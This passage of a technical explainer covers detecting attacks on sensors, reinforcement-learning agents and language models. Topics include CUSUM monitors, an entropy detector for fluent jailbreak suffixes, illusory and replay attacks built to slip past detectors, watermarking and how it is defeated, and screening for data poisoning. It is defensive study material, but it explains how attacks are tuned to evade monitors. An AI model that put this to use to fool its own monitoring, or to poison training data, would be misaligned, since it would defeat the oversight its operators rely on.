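The third result is so much longer because the shift is smaller than the slack. A 1 cm shift adds half a centimetre a minute to the sum on average, which makes 10 cm in 20 minutes. Under a 0.25 cm shift the sum tends to fall, and it reaches the threshold only through a run of chance deviations that the attack has made somewhat more likely. A smaller slack helps:

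| Test, with a false alarm every 98 days | 0.25 cm shift | 1 cm shift | 2 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 4.34 cm | 32 days | 40 hours | 1.7 hours |
| CUSUM, slack 0.5, threshold 10 | 35 hours | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| CUSUM, slack 0.125, threshold 32.4 | 4 hours | 38 minutes | 18 minutes |

All three tests detect only readings that are too low. A second sum can detect readings that are too high, but running both sums halves the time between false alarms to 49 days. The smaller slack seems the better choice for the station, since an extra 18 minutes matters little for a 1 cm error and the small errors would otherwise get into Sunday's training data. An operator could also run both versions, which takes only two additions a minute.

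The same formula can be applied to the attacker who lowers the readings by a millimetre a day. If the operator knew the true level exactly, CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 would usually raise the alarm around the third day, when the error is only about 3 mm. In practice, the flow meters aren't accurate enough for CUSUM to detect such a small error. Taking more readings from the same sensor wouldn't solve this, because it would average out the sensor's noise but not the flow meters' error.

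### When readings are correlated

The formula also assumes that each minute's gap is independent of the last. Waves in the basin or a slow sensor would make neighbouring gaps similar. If the correlation between successive gaps is 0.5 and halves with each further minute, the variance of a long sum is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be for independent gaps. Long runs of low readings then become much more common, and by a rough calculation, false alarms would come hours apart instead of 98 days apart.

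The operator could raise the threshold or remove the predictable part of each gap. Subtracting half of the previous gap from the current one leaves independent remainders, which restores the average of 98 days between false alarms. But it also shrinks a lasting 1 cm shift to 0.5 cm, while the noise shrinks only to 0.87 cm. If the slack and threshold stay at the same multiples of the noise, the average detection delay rises from 20 minutes to about 75. Most of the added delay is unavoidable, because each correlated reading partly repeats the others and so provides less new evidence.

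CUSUM did badly in both of the 2026 comparisons of detectors. In the November comparison, it took about 183 steps to raise an alarm, against 11 for the two-way detector, probably because the researchers applied it to standardized states instead of prediction errors. A simulated spacecraft coming in to land moves steadily away from its average position, so the sum grows even when nothing is wrong. CUSUM needs scores that stay near zero in clean runs, as prediction errors do when the predictions are good.

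### Setting the threshold on clean runs

Few real monitors have normally distributed errors, so operators usually set thresholds from recorded clean runs. These runs should be separate from the ones used to train the predictor, because a network's errors tend to be smaller on data it has already seen, which would make the threshold too low. For each policy, Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to measure how the scores normally vary over an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing.

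The second group of episodes mattered because a model's errors often grow late in an episode, for instance when a robot's feet hit the ground. When the researchers labelled the later part of completely clean runs as anomalous, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect something. Comparing each score with clean scores from the same time step removed the effect and cut the detection delay by 16 steps in one test. The station has no episodes, but its operator could calibrate separately for storms and dry weather.

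Choosing a threshold is a separate decision from choosing a score. In July's *OOD-RL-Bench*, which tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, the 2023 ensemble had the highest average AUROC, 0.874. It also had the longest average delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score in the clean validation data. With a threshold set that way, one extreme value in the clean data can make a good score nearly useless. A detector based on simple statistics of recent observations had an AUROC of 0.839 and an average delay of 49 steps. Its threshold was a high percentile of the clean scores.

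The November comparison set the threshold for almost every detector at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of clean steps raised an alarm. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would "detect" any fault in about 20 steps on average, so a detector with a delay of 11 steps is less than twice as fast as chance.

Combining flags from several frames can make a detector useful even if it raises too many false alarms on single frames. If a detector flags 1% of clean frames and 71% of altered ones, an operator might wait for three flags in any five frames. If frames were independent, five clean frames would trigger this rule about once in 100,000 tries, and five altered frames would trigger it 85% of the time. Real frames are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, and the operator should measure it on clean runs.

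Small errors in calibration matter more once scores accumulate. If the station's clean baseline is off by 1 mm in the wrong direction, the time between false alarms falls from 98 days to 16. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 cm instead of 1 cm, it falls to 19 days. To check directly, with 95% confidence, that the average interval is at least 98 days, the operator would need about 294 clean days, even with no false alarms. Replaying blocks of clean data in random order can give an earlier estimate, as long as the blocks are long enough to preserve the correlation between readings.

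### Monitoring text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A detector can monitor these probabilities. Earlier detectors used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to the model, to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. The first suffixes were mostly gibberish and easy to spot, but newer attacks produce fluent text with ordinary perplexity.

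Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply CUSUM to the model's uncertainty instead. The entropy at each position is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely. The detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's message. It subtracts the median entropy of those instructions from the entropy at each user token, divides by a robust estimate of the spread, and adds up the results with a slack of 0. A fluent suffix may contain no single surprising word and still keep the entropy slightly raised for dozens of tokens.

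The tests covered six open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all from older generations. Each model received 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five families of attack and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that overall perplexity could not separate the two groups. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. CUSUM scored between 0.77 and 0.85 across the models. The best detector that used perplexity in short windows scored between 0.74 and 0.83, and on one model the two were practically tied.

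Most of the improvement came from accumulating the signal across tokens. On LLaMA-2-7B, replacing a single-token threshold with CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy, and from 0.73 to 0.87 for the improbability of each token. Improbability performed better, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. CUSUM also gives an estimate of where the attack starts, which is the last point at which the sum was zero. About 80% of the prompts that raised an alarm on LLaMA-2-7B did so only inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless.

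Those figures imply false alarms on roughly 22% of the harmless prompts, far too many for a person to check. The detector is more useful for deciding which prompts to send to a slower detector, such as LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this screening reduced the number of LLaMA Guard checks by 42% with no loss in F1.

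The detector does worse on attacks its threshold wasn't tuned for. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of the tuning and tested on it, the average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the score for windowed perplexity. Part of the drop occurred because this test had far fewer attacks for the same number of harmless prompts. On LLaMA-2-7B, that change alone would lower F1 from 0.82 to about 0.56, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The rest of the drop is probably because the threshold doesn't suit new attacks. Successive tokens also depend strongly on each other, so CUSUM's guarantees on delay and false alarms don't apply, and the threshold has to be set by trial on sample prompts.

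For agents, the larger gap is that the experiments cover only suffixes in a user's message. Much of what an agent reads comes from web pages, emails and databases, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave to future work. A table of prices and a news article probably have different normal entropies, so a monitor might need a separate baseline for each tool. Some attacks may also leave entropy unchanged. For example, an email that gives the wrong address for invoices can be ordinary prose that makes the next word no harder to predict.

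## Attacks that imitate normal observations, and the checks that still expose them

The monitors described so far raise an alarm when readings differ from what a clean system would produce. An attacker who knows what clean readings look like can make the false ones similar enough to avoid the alarm, but usually does less damage as a result.

### The limit on any detector

Suppose a detector receives an agent's whole history of observations and actions, and raises an alarm for some histories. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is no attack, and its detection rate is the probability that it raises one under attack. If attacked and clean histories have the same distribution, the two rates are equal. A detector that raises an alarm in 3% of clean episodes will then do so in 3% of attacked ones, which is no better than guessing. A larger neural network wouldn't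 help, because this holds for any way of choosing which histories raise an alarm.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, built an attack model around this limit. Their attacker chooses false observations that make the agent's expected reward as low as possible, subject to

D(clean histories ‖ attacked histories) ≤ ε,

where D is the KL divergence. They call this an ε-illusory attack. If ε is zero and the attacker still changes something, it is a perfect illusory attack.

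A small ε also limits the detector. If the false-alarm rate is α and the detection rate is *p*, then

α ln(α/*p*) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − *p*)] ≤ ε,

because reducing a whole history to a yes-or-no answer can't make attacks easier to tell from normal operation. With α at 3%, a detector can flag at most 6% of attacked episodes if ε is 0.01 nats, and at most 17% if ε is 0.1. However, the divergence adds up over independent episodes. After 100 episodes at 0.01 nats each, the total is 1 nat and the most the detector could achieve is 69%. An attacker with a positive ε therefore runs a growing risk by continuing, while a perfect illusory attack can go on indefinitely.

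The simplest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the episode ends. With no attack, the average return is 1. An attacker who doesn't care about detection always reports the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0. But the agent then observes A in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3, a divergence of about 0.23 nats per episode. If one false alarm is allowed in 10,000 episodes, detecting the attack takes at least about 40 episodes on average.

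The perfect illusory attacker always lies when the state is A, but only half the time when it is B. The agent now observes A only when the true state is B and the attacker lies, which happens in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the normal frequency. The average return is 1/6, so hiding the attack costs the attacker a sixth of the possible damage. (Rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action would give these returns.)

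Anyone who received the true rewards would soon notice a fall from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't receive them, because it calculates its reward from its own observations. The pumping station has the same weakness. If the level readings are false, the log shows no overflow while the street floods. A resident could report the flood, but no analysis of the log could reveal it.

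### Illusory attacks in simulation

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). Their detector combined the 2023 ensemble of dynamics models with a CUSUM rule, which they tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of clean episodes. For comparison, they also trained an older type of attack that limits only the size of each change. The table shows results at the larger of two size limits, giving the agent's average reward and the share of episodes that set off the detector. The perfect attacks had a looser size limit than the other two.

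| Task | Reward with no attack | Older attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attacks raised alarms about as often as clean episodes did, as the limit predicts. They eliminated nearly all the reward in CartPole and HalfCheetah but only 29% in Hopper, so the amount of damage an attacker must give up to stay hidden varies widely between tasks.

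The 0% alarm rate for attacked HalfCheetah episodes is odd, because clean episodes raised alarms 3.1% of the time. An operator could use this difference, since 100 clean episodes in a row would produce no false alarms only about 4% of the time. An unusually long run without alarms is therefore worth investigating, though this evidence takes many episodes to gather and a careful attacker could avoid leaving it.

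The attackers knew the physics of each task, could practise against the agent, and had the advantage of an ε that the researchers adjusted to the detector's sensitivity. Few real attackers would know as much. Two methods of making the policy more robust, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, improved performance by only 15% and 8% on average against the older attacks at the larger size limit.

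The researchers also asked ten graduate students to watch short clips and say whether the system looked the same as in an introductory video. The students flagged 81% to 83% of clips with older attacks, 32% of clips with illusory attacks and 34% of clips with no attack. The older attacks were easy to spot, but these results are weak evidence about whether people can spot illusory ones. The students saw at most 12 clips of each kind, some only ten frames long. Even if all 120 answers for each kind were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between illusory and clean clips would be about 12 percentage points. An experienced operator who watches the same plant every day might also do much better than a student who has seen one video.

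### Less damage at a time, for longer

An attacker who can't achieve a divergence of zero has to trade the damage they do against how long they go undetected. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, worked out this trade-off for an attacker who intercepts and replaces the agent's actions. The detector receives the states and the agent's intended actions, and its evidence of an attack is that the system no longer responds to those actions as it should.

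The information rate I measures how detectable an attack is. It is the KL divergence between the next-state distributions with and without the attack, averaged over the states and actions that occur. By Lorden's bound, a lower I means a longer minimum detection delay, so the attacker tries to reduce the agent's reward while keeping I low.

In a simulated stock-control problem, Russo and Proutiere compared attacks that did similar damage. The optimal CUSUM test took roughly three times as long to detect the attack designed for a low information rate as to detect one that only limited how far each action could change. The stealthier attacker chose actions at random, like the illusory attacker who lies half the time in state B. This helps because random choices are harder to distinguish from the system's own randomness.

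An operator could use the same mathematics to compare two policies before deployment. By using an upper bound on I, Russo and Proutiere can find the least detectable attack for any given loss of reward by solving a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The operator could do this for each policy and choose the one whose least detectable attack is easier to detect. The method needs a good model of the system, and Russo and Proutiere left attacks on observations to later work.

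An attacker can do more total damage by making smaller changes. With normally distributed noise, the information rate is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the minimum detection delay. If the harm per minute is proportional to the shift, the total harm before the alarm doubles. This helps an attacker who wants to waste electricity, but not one who wants to flood the street, because in an ordinary storm nothing overflows until the error reaches 15 cm. A safety margin therefore also helps detection, because it forces the attacker to make changes large enough to notice.

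### False images that make sense

According to Sun and colleagues, the illusory method doesn't scale to images. Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a generative model to produce false frames and has two versions. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. One version removes the pedestrian from the scene. The other shows an imagined sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing, and each false frame follows naturally from the previous one.

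Sun and colleagues tried two detectors on Freeway, the road-crossing game. Both measured how much the image changed from one frame to the next. One raised an alarm after three unusually large changes in a row, and the other used a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test. Neither detected either version of SHIFT. However, they also missed a one-degree rotation of the image, a slight sideways shift, and two of the three older attacks at the smallest pixel setting, so they weren't very demanding tests. The paper reports only whether each detector caught an attack, not how often it raised false alarms.

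A third detector, DIRE, looks for signs that a generative model made an image. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on DIRE's output, and it flagged 95% to 98% of ordinary generated frames from Freeway and Pong but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. They suspect that steering the images towards a harmful action removes the signs that DIRE relies on. The classifier was not trained on any SHIFT frames, and adding some might raise its detection rate until the attacker changed the method again.

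An attacker may not need to alter every frame. In Pong, SHIFT edited at most a quarter of the frames, at moments when the choice of action mattered most. The score of an agent whose defence cleans up noisy images still fell from 21 to about −10. A rule that waits for three suspicious frames in a row could easily miss such an attack.

Sun and colleagues argue that attackers on image-based agents face a three-way trade-off. They want a false image to change something that matters to the decision, to fit what the agent has already seen, and to stay close to the true scene. Existing attacks achieve at most two of these:

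| Attack | What the agent receives | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel noise | The true scene, slightly altered | Often nothing, but image-cleaning defences remove most of its effect |
| SHIFT, edited scene | The crossing without the pedestrian | The pedestrian vanishes between two frames |
| SHIFT, imagined sequence | The road beyond the crossing | A single view of the true scene |

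Current attacks show this trade-off, but there is no proof that every attack must. Sun and colleagues call a better balance of all three an open problem, and a future attack might show the pedestrian walking calmly out of view.

### Information the attacker doesn't control

The limit on detectors applies only to the history that the attacker can falsify. If the operator has another measurement that the attacker can't alter, the false readings must also agree with it. This is much harder, because an attacker who matches the distribution of one sensor's readings still doesn't know the other sensor's random errors or its reading at any particular minute.

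A single true frame from a trusted source can expose SHIFT's imagined sequence if it reaches the agent in time and the comparison focuses on the right details. In Freeway, the imagined frames resemble the true ones so closely in structure that a check on overall similarity would probably pass them, so comparing the positions of the cars would work better.

The timing of such checks matters too. If a worker reads the station's wall gauge every Monday at nine, an attacker who knows the schedule can restore the true readings on Monday morning. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule still has a 5 in 7 chance of fitting a two-day attack between readings. Checks at random times, averaging one a day, would miss a two-day attack about 14% of the time.

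A second level sensor gives a continuous check. When the operator subtracts one sensor's reading from the other's, the true level cancels out, so the flow meters' errors no longer matter. The difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 cm, and its daily average is accurate to about 0.04 cm. If an attacker lowers one sensor's readings by a millimetre a day, the 2 mm discrepancy on the second day is more than five times that uncertainty. In practice, two untampered sensors could easily drift apart by more than 2 mm as they age, and this drift would limit how small a manipulation the check can detect. The difference also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the operator can find out by comparing both with the wall gauge.

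Extra sensors help only while the attacker doesn't control them all. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) discusses defences that switch between redundant sensors. These defences work well if the attacker has compromised only a few sensors, and otherwise perform about as well as ordinary monitoring. Two sensors on the same network cable may count as one for this purpose.

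The operator can also protect the channel between the sensor and the controller, as Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend. A sensor that shares a secret key with the controller can send a short code with each reading, computed from the key, the reading and the time. An attacker who has access to the cable but not the key can't compute the right code for a false reading, and the timestamp shows when a reading is old. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) mentions timestamps as one defence against recorded data.

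Authentication seems the natural first step because it stops most tampering between the sensor and the controller and needs few resources. It does not protect against tampering that happens before the authentication code is added. If someone lifts the sensor out of the water, it sends false readings with valid codes. Likewise, a signature on an email to a language-model agent can confirm who sent it, but not that the contents are true.

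### Replayed recordings

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and later sends them in place of the live ones. The attacker needs access to the sensor's signal but not a model of the plant. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. According to Naha and colleagues, it sent commands that raised the pressure in the centrifuges while replacing the true measurements with earlier recordings.

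Replay comes close to a perfect illusory attack but requires none of the mathematics. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) point out that once a system is in a steady state, old and live readings have exactly the same statistics. On a dry night at the station, with steady inflow and the level held near its target, last night's recording looks just like tonight's readings. In a storm, the flow meter readings would soon stop matching the recording, so the attacker would choose a dry night.

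### Adding a secret signal

Physical watermarking makes live sensor readings distinguishable from a replayed recording. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and keeps a record of them. Live readings must show the system's response to these changes, whereas a recording shows its response to older ones.

Suppose the station's controller varies the pump so that each minute the water stands a small random distance φ above or below the level it would otherwise have. Let *z* be the sensor's reading minus the level expected without the watermark. Then

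live reading: *z* = φ + noise,

replayed reading: *z* = φ′ + noise,

where φ′ is the displacement at the time of the recording. The operator knows φ and subtracts it from *z*. If U is the variance of φ and W the variance of the noise, the remaining gap has variance W when the reading is live. When the reading is a replay, the gap is φ′ − φ + noise, with variance W + 2U. One U comes from the old watermark, which shouldn't be there, and the other from the current watermark, which is missing.

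A chi-squared test detects the extra variance. It squares each gap, divides by W and adds up the results over a window of *n* minutes. The total averages *n* with live readings and *n*(1 + 2U/W) under replay. Without a watermark, U is zero, so the averages are equal and the test can't distinguish a replay from live readings. At the station, W is 1 cm². If φ has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the hourly total averages 60 for live readings and 90 for a replay. An alarm threshold of 88 gives a false alarm in 1% of hours and detects a replay in about half of them.

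That test discards useful evidence because squaring removes the sign. The gap under replay contains −φ, so it tends to be negative when the watermark pushes the water up and positive when it pushes the water down. Live gaps have no such correlation. Salimi, Dey and Ahlén (2018), in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking*, therefore run a CUSUM on the joint distribution of the gap and the watermark. With *r* = U/W, the information per minute at the station is

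½[2*r* − ln(1 + 2*r*)] + ½ ln[(1 + 2*r*)/(1 + *r*)].

The first term comes from the size of the gap and the second from its correlation with the watermark. The sum simplifies to *r* − ½ ln(1 + *r*), which Liu and colleagues' formula also gives for a single sensor. For *r* = 0.25 the terms are 0.047 and 0.091 nats, so the correlation supplies about two thirds of the evidence. With a false alarm every 98 days, also using the correlation cuts the minimum average detection delay from about 4.2 hours to 1.4.

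Some systems take longer to respond. If the pump's effect took three minutes to reach the sensor, the operator would have to compare each gap with the watermark from three minutes earlier. Naha and colleagues make this adjustment for such systems.

Randomness in an agent's choice of actions already acts as a kind of watermark. If the operator records each action and predicts the next observation from it, a replayed observation won't match the prediction. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state lacks this protection unless someone adds randomness to its actions.

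### What the watermark costs

Every random change moves the system slightly away from its best setting. The station's pump removes about 15 m³ a minute at full speed, and shifting the level of a 500 m² basin by 1 cm takes 5 m³. The pump also has to undo each displacement before making the next one, so the variation in pumping is large:

| Typical displacement of the water | Typical variation in pumping, as a share of full speed | Minimum average delay, with a false alarm every 98 days |
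|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 9% | 10 hours |
| 0.5 cm | 24% | 1.4 hours |
| 1 cm | 47% | 18 minutes |

A pump that changes speed by a quarter every minute would wear out early. The operator could change the watermark less often and accept a longer delay in detecting a replay attack. But the watermark would still add wear every day, and an attack might never come. A second sensor on a separate cable is probably better value for this station. Watermarking makes more sense where another sensor is impractical, or where the system responds strongly to small changes in its commands.

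Salimi and colleagues derive how much a watermark degrades control of a simple linear system with one sensor. They measure performance by a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared control effort, where lower is better, and find that the watermark increases this sum in proportion to the watermark's variance. In the stable system they simulate, the formula implies that a watermark with a tenth of the variance of the system's random disturbances increases the sum by about 11%.

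For systems with several controls, Liu and colleagues look for the watermark that makes replay easiest to detect for a fixed loss of control performance. The best watermark usually puts all its randomness into one fixed combination of the controls, the one with the most detectable effect for the performance lost. Because operators rarely know their system exactly, Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that estimates the system's response from its commands and readings and adjusts the watermark and detector as it learns. The algorithm provably converges to the best design. Operators should make sure that the readings are genuine while the algorithm is learning.

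Turning the watermark on only periodically, as in one design that Naha and colleagues cite, also limits the loss in control performance. Another option is to mark the sensor's readings instead of the commands and remove the mark at the controller, which leaves control performance unchanged. However, Naha and colleagues warn that marking the readings may fail if the attacker can read the signal before the sensor adds the mark.

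### What defeats a watermark

The watermark has to stay secret. Salimi and colleagues assume the attacker may know its statistics but not its actual random values. An attacker who can read the commands on their way to the pump learns those values, and one who also has a good model of the basin can fake readings that respond correctly to the watermark. The illusory attackers in Franzmeyer and colleagues' model observe the agent's actions, so a watermark wouldn't expose them. The command channel therefore needs protection from eavesdropping, even when revealing the commands would otherwise be harmless.

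A watermark also won't reveal an attacker who subtracts 20 cm from every live reading, because subtracting a constant leaves the response to the watermark in place. The operator still needs a second sensor, or a CUSUM on the size of the gap, to find this kind of error.

Porter and colleagues also describe the zero-dynamics attack, which the readings don't reveal because the attacker changes parts of the system that the sensors don't measure or cancels the effects before they reach the readings. If the station had two connected basins and a single sensor for their combined volume, an attacker could flood one basin by emptying the other into it, and the readings would stay correct. Such attacks usually require almost complete knowledge of the system. Changing how the plant behaves can expose them, but few operators can do that. In this example, putting a sensor in each basin would solve the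 problem.

Porter and colleagues extend watermarking to systems whose behaviour changes over time, such as a moving vehicle, and test it on a simulated one. They prove that their tests detect a general class of replay attacks, but only if the attack continues indefinitely and the watermark varies all the controls independently. The most efficient watermark in Liu and colleagues' analysis doesn't meet the second condition, because it varies only a single combination of controls. An attack of limited length may end before enough evidence has built up to detect it. With a typical displacement of 0.5 cm at the station, an hour-long replay would often end before the alarm.

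## Screening training data before the agent learns from it

An attack that ends before any alarm goes off still leaves false rows in the log. The station's operator has until Sunday night to find them, and can study the whole week at once instead of judging each minute as it arrives. The operator records where each row came from, keeps a small set of verified rows, and scores the rest. The operator then removes the suspicious rows or gives them less weight, retrains the policy, and compares it with one trained on the full log.

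### Provenance and verified rows

A provenance record lists which sensor produced a row, when, and which programs handled it on the way to the log. It can also hold a hash, a short code computed from the row's contents. If each hash also covers the previous row's hash, and the operator keeps a copy of the latest one out of the attacker's reach, nobody can edit earlier rows without creating a mismatch. Provenance can't show whether a reading was true when the sensor sent it. It helps most after someone discovers tampering. If an engineer learns in June that someone tampered with a sensor in March, the operator can find every affected row and every policy that learned from one.

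Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so the images can change after the collection is compiled. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection by buying expired web domains. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000. A hash of each image, taken when the collection was compiled, would have exposed any replacement.

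Verified rows are ones checked against a trusted reference. At the station, these could be the minutes when a worker read the gauge on the wall. They need to be reliable. Han and colleagues report that in one earlier test, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than guessing. Looking through the data is a poor way to verify it. In the same earlier work, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had been slightly altered but still had correct labels. An independent measurement, even a coarse one like the gauge, is probably a better check than carefully reading the log.

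### Scoring the rows

The simplest score is a row's distance from the bulk of the data, adjusted for how the columns normally vary together. A reading of 160 cm is ordinary, and so is an overflow penalty during a storm, but a row with both is odd. Outlier distance relies on poisoned rows being unusual and genuine rows being ordinary. The second condition is a problem for an agent because its most useful experience is often rare. A three-hour storm fills 180 of the week's 10,080 rows, or 1.8%. An operator who always discarded the most unusual 2% could discard the entire storm, and the next policy would learn nothing from it.

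Residual trimming scores each record by how badly a model predicts it. The best-known version is TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues published in 2018. It fits a model to all the data, keeps the records with the smallest errors, up to a fixed share of the total, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

Suppose the station's operator uses TRIM to estimate the sensor's average offset from the level that the flow meters predict, after a two-day attack that falsified 29% of the week's rows. If the attacker subtracted 20 cm, the first estimate is −5.7 cm. Genuine rows are then about 5.7 cm from the estimate and false rows about 14.3 cm, so dropping the 29% of rows farthest from it removes the false rows and little else. If the attacker subtracted only 2 cm, noise makes the two groups overlap. TRIM's final selection still contains 39% of the false rows and leaves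 out 16% of the genuine ones, so the estimated offset shrinks only from 0.57 cm to about 0.27 cm.

Both calculations assume that the operator knows how many rows are false. An operator who guessed 10% would still have an offset of about 4 cm after the cruder attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, point out that most such defences need this share in advance, although it is unknown in practice. In a synthetic example, they gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some once these made up about 24% of the data. They attribute this to enough poisoned points pulling the fitted line towards themselves that genuine points have the larger errors and TRIM discards those instead.

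Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also built an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection, and tested it on four datasets, including loan interest rates and household electricity use. When the attacker gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the defences made predictions worse than using no defence. This is partly because a well-hidden attack does less damage, so losing genuine data can easily do more harm than the attack.

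Their own defence, BayesClean, scores a record by how far it lies outside the range that a model considers plausible. The model is a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance. For a record with inputs *x*, the variance is

σ² = 1/β + *x*ᵀΣ*x*,

where 1/β is the estimated noise in the data and the second term is the model's uncertainty about its own coefficients. BayesClean rejects records that lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. It estimates the noise from the data, so when poisoned and genuine records disagree, the estimate grows and the accepted range widens. The operator doesn't have to guess the share of poison or supply a verified set.

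In the tests, TRIM and two similar methods mostly did well when few points were poisoned and badly when many were. BayesClean beat most of the alternatives once the poisoned share passed 20% to 30%, even when the attacker was trying to hide, and was competitive with them against small, crude attacks. The station's two-day attack poisons enough of the data for BayesClean to have the advantage. Some of that advantage probably comes from its wider accepted range, which makes it less likely to discard genuine data. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model but not the defence, so the results don't show how BayesClean would handle someone who placed every false record just inside that range.

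Rejection on negative impact (RONI), which dates from work on spam filters in the late 2000s, measures how a record affects the trained model. The operator trains once with the record and once without it, tests both models on a verified set, and rejects the record if including it makes the results worse. Testing each row of the station's log separately would take over 10,000 retrainings, or 168 if the operator tested an hour of rows at a time. One hour is 0.6% of the data, so its effect could easily be smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. RONI also detects only harm that appears on the verified set, so it misses a backdoor whose trigger isn't in that set.

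A related method, DUTI, searches for the training records that most influence a model's error on a small trusted set. It generally did well in tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who attribute this to the trusted set, but it did poorly on one of the four datasets.

### Using confirmed poison

All of these scores treat deviation from something normal as suspicious. An operator who has already confirmed a few poisoned records can instead look for more like them. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, does this for images. A neural network first learns, from a separate dataset, to turn images into lists of numbers in such a way that similar images get similar lists. SAGE then compares each unverified image *i* with every verified image *j* and computes

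score(*i*) = Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ)*g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ).

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two lists, *g*ⱼ is 1 for confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The score is the weighted share of poison among the verified images, and SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The main experiments used 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. SAGE therefore removes an image only if its similarity to the poisoned examples gives them, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

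Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard training set of 50,000 small photographs, with 500 of them poisoned. They tried three attacks that make a classifier mislabel one chosen image, each at three strengths. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and never removed more than 2% of the data. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. The table gives the results for one attack at medium strength, along with two defences that need no verified set. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours, and EPIC removes images that are isolated from the rest during training.

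| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them, out of 500 | Successful attacks, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 1 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 2 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 1 |

The counts of poisoned images are better evidence of how well the screening worked than the attack rates. Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned images in place and still seemed to stop 17 of the 19 attacks. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, although removing 225 of 50,000 images should barely affect it. Something else about the retraining probably changed too, and that may have weakened the attack by itself.

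SAGE did less well in other tests. On a collection with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images. Against four backdoor attacks, it cut the success rate from at least 90% to between 13% and 46%. SAGE discarded about 200 clean images when it was given a balanced set of clean examples from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were chosen at random.

SAGE's biggest practical problem is getting the two confirmed poisoned images it needs. When 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two, and an inspector who misses 86% of poisoned images would have to check over 1,400. SAGE therefore seems most useful for cleaning up after an operator has discovered an attack some other way. Han and colleagues tested it only on images, and didn't test it against attackers who deliberately make their poisoned images unlike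 each other.

### Removing rows and retraining

Giving extreme rows less influence is a gentler alternative to removing them. For example, the operator can train the model with a penalty on large errors that is proportional to their size instead of their square. One version of this, Huber regression, did poorly on three of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' four datasets, so it is no substitute for finding the false rows. With either approach, the operator should quarantine suspicious rows instead of deleting them, because a later check may show that they came from a real storm.

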